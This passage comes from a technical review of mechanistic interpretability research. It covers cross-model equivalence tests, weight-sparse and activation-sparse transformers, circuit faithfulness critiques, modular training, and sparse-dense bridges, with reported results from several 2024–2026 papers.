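If a small model and a large one work in the same way, an explanation of the small model should also apply to the large one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test, without knowing the explanation, whether two models work in the same way. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

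To apply this to two models, they make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. Then they measure how close two networks are by how well a linear map can translate one's activations into the other's. If a model is always closer to its own variants than to the other model, the score is 0. If it is closer to its own variants only half the time, the two models are indistinguishable on this measure and the score is 1.

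Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that shared a procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01.

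They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the "John and Mary" task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 and another in Pythia. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia-2.8B matched Pythia-160M, which is about 17 times smaller, so an explanation of the small model might be enough for both on this task.

This is a promising way to test transfer directly, but it can't yet replace analysis of the larger model. Researchers need a circuit for each model before they can make the variants, and each circuit may be only one of many that fit. Two Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high with GPT-2 models, for reasons Sun and Toneva could not explain.

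### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

On a strict view, if two incompatible explanations pass the same tests, passing is no reason to believe one over the other. Success on a toy network then shows that a method can find an explanation that fits, but not that it has found the mechanism. Even planting a known program in the network doesn't fully solve this, because a different program may fit the network equally well. To make a claim about a production model's mechanism, a researcher would also need evidence that rules out the alternatives in that model.

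A more pragmatic view is that having several valid explanations is harmless if they all predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions. On this view, success on a toy network is a reason to expect a method's explanations to predict the effects of the kinds of intervention that researchers tested. Researchers would have to test those predictions again in a production model, but would not have to show that the explanation is unique.

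The pragmatic view seems reasonable for most purposes, including editing a model or correcting a known fault. But it applies only when the explanations agree on every input and intervention that matters. The two accounts of the XOR circuit disagree about what happens if someone patches the fourth neuron, and Friedman and colleagues' simplified models stopped agreeing with the originals when the inputs changed. Researchers can often check every case in a toy network, but only a sample in a production model.

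## Can large models be trained to be modular enough to understand?

The methods described so far analyze models that have already been trained. Researchers can instead train a model to be easier to break into parts. This has worked on small language models and has produced some of the most detailed circuits found so far. But the best-tested approach needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, so nobody has built an interpretable model that could compete with a production model.

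### Removing almost every weight

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. At most points in the network, they also kept only the largest quarter of the activations.

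Limiting a model's connections discourages mixing, as sparsity penalties did in small networks. The limit is on the number of nonzero weights, so a model can have more neurons without more connections.

To see whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and another is to work out from a variable's first line whether it holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They used training to choose which nodes to keep, and fixed each of the others at its average activation. A node is one neuron, one channel in an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual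 stream. Nodes are therefore much smaller than the whole attention heads in the "John and Mary" circuit.

Circuits in the sparse model needed only about one sixteenth as many connections to reach a given loss on the tasks as circuits in a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model and leaving the rest intact made the model much worse at the task. The circuits therefore passed both of the usual tests, which small circuits in ordinary models rarely do. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but weakened its predictions. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

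### A circuit for closing strings

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a later attention head looks for the position where the first neuron was active and copies the value of the second. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

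The head's query is nearly constant, so the first neuron alone determines where the head attends. Anthropic's attribution graphs, by contrast, usually don't show why a head attends to a particular word.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the model is not perfectly modular even here. Gao and colleagues think someone could work out this circuit from its connections alone, without a task to guide the search. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand. The parts of each have at least 100 connections in total. They chose all three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

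### An error that carried over to dense models

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head in the sparse model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, instead of counting brackets as a programmer would. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, so the model closes it with one bracket. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, so the model uses two. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no further brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to wrongly use only one. Extra open brackets in an earlier comment raise the average, so we would expect them to cause the opposite mistake, closing a flat list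 with two brackets.

Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. Like the circuit, the full sparse model failed on long nested lists, and its errors tracked the strength of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on these lists.

This is a direct case of transfer, because an explanation of a readable model led researchers to an error in dense models whose internals they had not analysed. It is good evidence that the readable model can suggest where to look, but weaker evidence that the dense models average brackets in the same way. The researchers tested only the dense models' behaviour, and a small model could fail on long lists for several reasons. These dense models were also far less capable than production models.

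### Small circuits can still mislead

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then gave the search a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Ordinary text would not teach a model this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The search can therefore assemble a circuit that the model never uses as a circuit.

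The search for circuits can also give the wrong explanation for a real ability. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The two names in Drori's search examples always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuit and in the full model.

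Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori now suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones, so the criticism may apply less strongly to the original circuits. Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits are not fully faithful by stricter standards. Their bracket result is more reliable because they tested its predictions on the full model. Drori blames the method of searching for circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training. In reply, a researcher on parameter decomposition suggested using random or adversarial ablations in the search, because a search over many nodes can pick removals whose errors cancel.

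One way to judge sparse training without this search is to study individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight at a time to zero and found the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%. They repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably:

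| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

One neuron in the Python model seemed simply to detect numbers. It had nine nonzero input weights, and the rules for them distinguished numbers with one, two or three digits.

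Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but most of the remaining weights still had no reliable description. The share that can be described could be higher than measured, because the descriptive rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning. The rules also cover only when a weight matters and don't fully explain what it does.

### The cost of sparse weights

AI processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers. According to figures that Gao and colleagues cite, an H100 processor does about 16 times as many operations per second in its dense matrix units as in its other circuits. Scattered zeros prevent a model from making full use of the matrix units. Training is also inefficient because the procedure must calculate changes to every weight before selecting the few to keep. Gao and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the inefficiency, but they don't expect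 models with scattered zeros ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

Besides the problem of cost, Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Even if they succeed, complex behaviour could require circuits too large for a person to read. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

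### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

An approach that takes less compute leaves the weights dense but allows only a few neurons to be active at a time. In 2022, Elhage and others introduced an activation function, SoLU, for a similar purpose. It discouraged neurons from being active together without strictly limiting how many could be, and it increased the share of neurons that seemed to respond to one concept. But they noted that it could hide a neuron's other meanings instead of removing them.

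In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories, keeping only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer on each token. They asked a language model to describe a sample of neurons and then use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Its predictions for the sparse model were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons (guessing would score 50%). The improvement therefore came mostly from limiting activity, not from adding neurons.

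The circuits were small too. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability that the model gave to "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". On 15 other prompts, the typical circuit had 12 neurons, although one prompt needed more than 50. The researchers found these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's concerns also apply here.

Reducing the limit on active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same, according to a formula fitted to 35 models. This makes the approach look easier to scale than weight sparsity, but the researchers have tried it only on a tiny model that has little general knowledge and does little abstract reasoning. The approach also leaves attention unconstrained.

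Mixture-of-experts models also use only part of their network on each token, but Korznikov and colleagues note that the units inside the experts remain polysemantic. Gao and colleagues are interested in combining experts with sparse weights, which might improve both efficiency and interpretability.

### Dividing a network into modules

Other researchers have tried to produce whole modules instead of readable neurons or weights. The brain-inspired method that penalizes long connections gave tidy toy networks, and its inventors hoped that it would help other interpretability tools. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The measure was how far a circuit's output differed from the full network's, so lower is better:

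| Training | Circuit for circles | Circuit for straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| Sparsity penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| Full brain-inspired method | 1.27 | 1.33 |

Most of the gain came from the sparsity penalty. The full method's further advantage was clear for circles but well within the margin of error for straight lines. The full method made the search for circuits only about 2% faster, and training with it needed about 1.5 times as much memory. These results give little reason to expect the penalty on long connections to make circuit finding practical in large models.

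Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used a similar penalty on networks that learn by trial and error to move around a small grid. An algorithm then grouped the neurons by their connections and how often they were active together, and the groups corresponded to directions of movement. In the clearest examples, disabling one group reduced moves along its axis by 83% to 95%, while the network could still move sensibly along the other axes. With a weaker penalty, disabling one of the groups reduced the matching moves by only 42%.

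At the point where modules appeared, success rates were about 11% to 13% lower than normal in two environments and 0.8% lower in the third. Training took 17% longer on average. The automatic detection is useful because nobody could find modules by eye in a large network. But these networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the task divides neatly into directions.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained image classifiers on 100 categories of photograph. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules and let only the most active module pass on its output for each image. Training rewarded a clear choice of module for each image and equal use of the modules across many images. The researchers did not assign categories to the modules.

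They compared this competition with ordinary training and with a penalty, proposed by Golechha and colleagues, that concentrates connections within chosen groups of neurons. The "class information" below measures how much the most active module reveals about an image's category, from 0 to a maximum of about 1.39. To get the ablation gap, they removed each module and compared the loss of accuracy on the categories that mostly used it with the loss on the others. The last two columns give the gaps for the second and third hidden layers after the image-processing stage:

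| Training | Accuracy | Class information | Gap, second layer | Gap, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Clustering penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

The clustering penalty separated the network's connections into modules, but these carried almost no more information about the categories than blocks of an ordinary network. Competition produced much more recognisable modules, such as ones that mainly handled dogs or vehicles, with little loss of accuracy. In the second layer, though, removing one of these modules was hardly more selective than removing an arbitrary block of an ordinary network. The clustering penalty improved selectivity more in that layer, but the network used its modules unequally, with most categories in the third layer depending on fewer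 than two of the four. Competition gave the best result in the third layer.

The method also worked in a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, which are standard designs. With 16 modules in the original network, accuracy was 56.8% with competition and 51.0% with a learned router like those in mixtures of experts. But knowing that a module handles dogs does not explain how it recognises them. The researchers divided only one to three layers, so they cannot yet follow a computation from module to module through a whole network.

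### Bridges to an existing model

A readable sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with "bridges", which translate activations between them while the sparse model trains. Each attention and MLP layer has a bridge before it. Besides predicting text, the sparse model has to work when a run begins in one model and finishes in the other. For example, if a run starts in the dense model, crosses the bridge after the second layer and ends in the sparse model, its prediction should match the dense model's own.

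To test the bridges, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotes. They set this channel to its single-quote value on a prompt with a double quote, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second experiment made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True", as it would after "while True", but the effect was weaker.

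These results are preliminary because they cover only two tasks in a four-layer dense model, and the researchers chose the channels by hand. They show that researchers can use the sparse model to find a direction that influences the dense model. Activation patching might find such a direction without a second model, and the experiments don't show that the dense model processes the information in the same steps as the sparse model. For large models, Gao and colleagues propose training bridges only for an important narrow topic, such as deception or refusing requests, because covering everything would cost too much.

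Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model from scratch. They approximate each weight matrix of an existing model as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A reads from a few inputs, and the matching row of B writes to a few outputs, forming a unit that researchers can test or ablate. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values then reduced the loss to 3.44, slightly better than the 3.45 of a weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and the method used less than 1% as much text as training from scratch. The two models had circuits of similar size on two tasks, but on two others the model trained from scratch had no circuit whose removal did much damage.

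This is a large saving, but the comparison model kept about a third of its weights, so it was far denser than the sparsest models Gao and colleagues trained. The final adjustment also rewards predicting text rather than matching GPT-2's computation, so the two models may now compute differently. Yan and colleagues have applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

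### Does a readable model explain a dense one?

There are some reasons to expect sparse and dense models to use the same mechanisms. The same tokens are hard for both to predict, and Gao and colleagues report that their losses are about as similar as those of two dense models with different starting weights. The bracket error also appeared in both. If a dense model is a compressed version of a larger sparse network, as the theory of superposition suggests, a sparse model might show the same computation in a more readable form.

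Korznikov and colleagues tested part of this idea by training a layer of 1,024 ordinary, dense neurons to imitate one of their layers with 8,192 sparse neurons. Most of the activity linked to each sparse neuron was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, expressions of time and other unrelated things. This shows that compression can turn readable neurons into polysemantic ones, but because the researchers started with the sparse layer, it doesn't show that an ordinary dense model contains a hidden sparse one.

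Earlier experiments give less reason to expect a sparse model to use the same algorithm as a dense one. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks draw almost the same picture, but knowing which weight opens the mouth in the tidy network does not help anyone edit the other. Small transformers switched between the clock and pizza algorithms when researchers changed only the strength of attention. Sun and Toneva found little similarity between GPT-2 and Pythia models on the "John and Mary" task, although both families are dense. Forbidding 99.9% of a model's connections is a much bigger change than the differences in these experiments, and it could easily favour a different algorithm. Comparing the models' losses would not reveal this, because different algorithms can make similar predictions.

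A readable model is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses about a dense one, as the toy network was when researchers looked for the clock in GPT-J. Researchers still need to test each hypothesis by intervening in the dense model. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

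Readable models can also serve as test cases for other methods, since they process ordinary language but have units that researchers can inspect directly. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer of their model, giving each the correct number of units and the correct limit on how many could be active. The autoencoder reconstructed the layer's output with 3.8% error, but its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 with those of the closest real neurons. The transcoder, which predicted the output from the layer's input, reached 0.71. This is a reason to prefer transcoders for studying MLP layers, though this layer was unusually favourable to both methods because its output was a sum of eight known directions.
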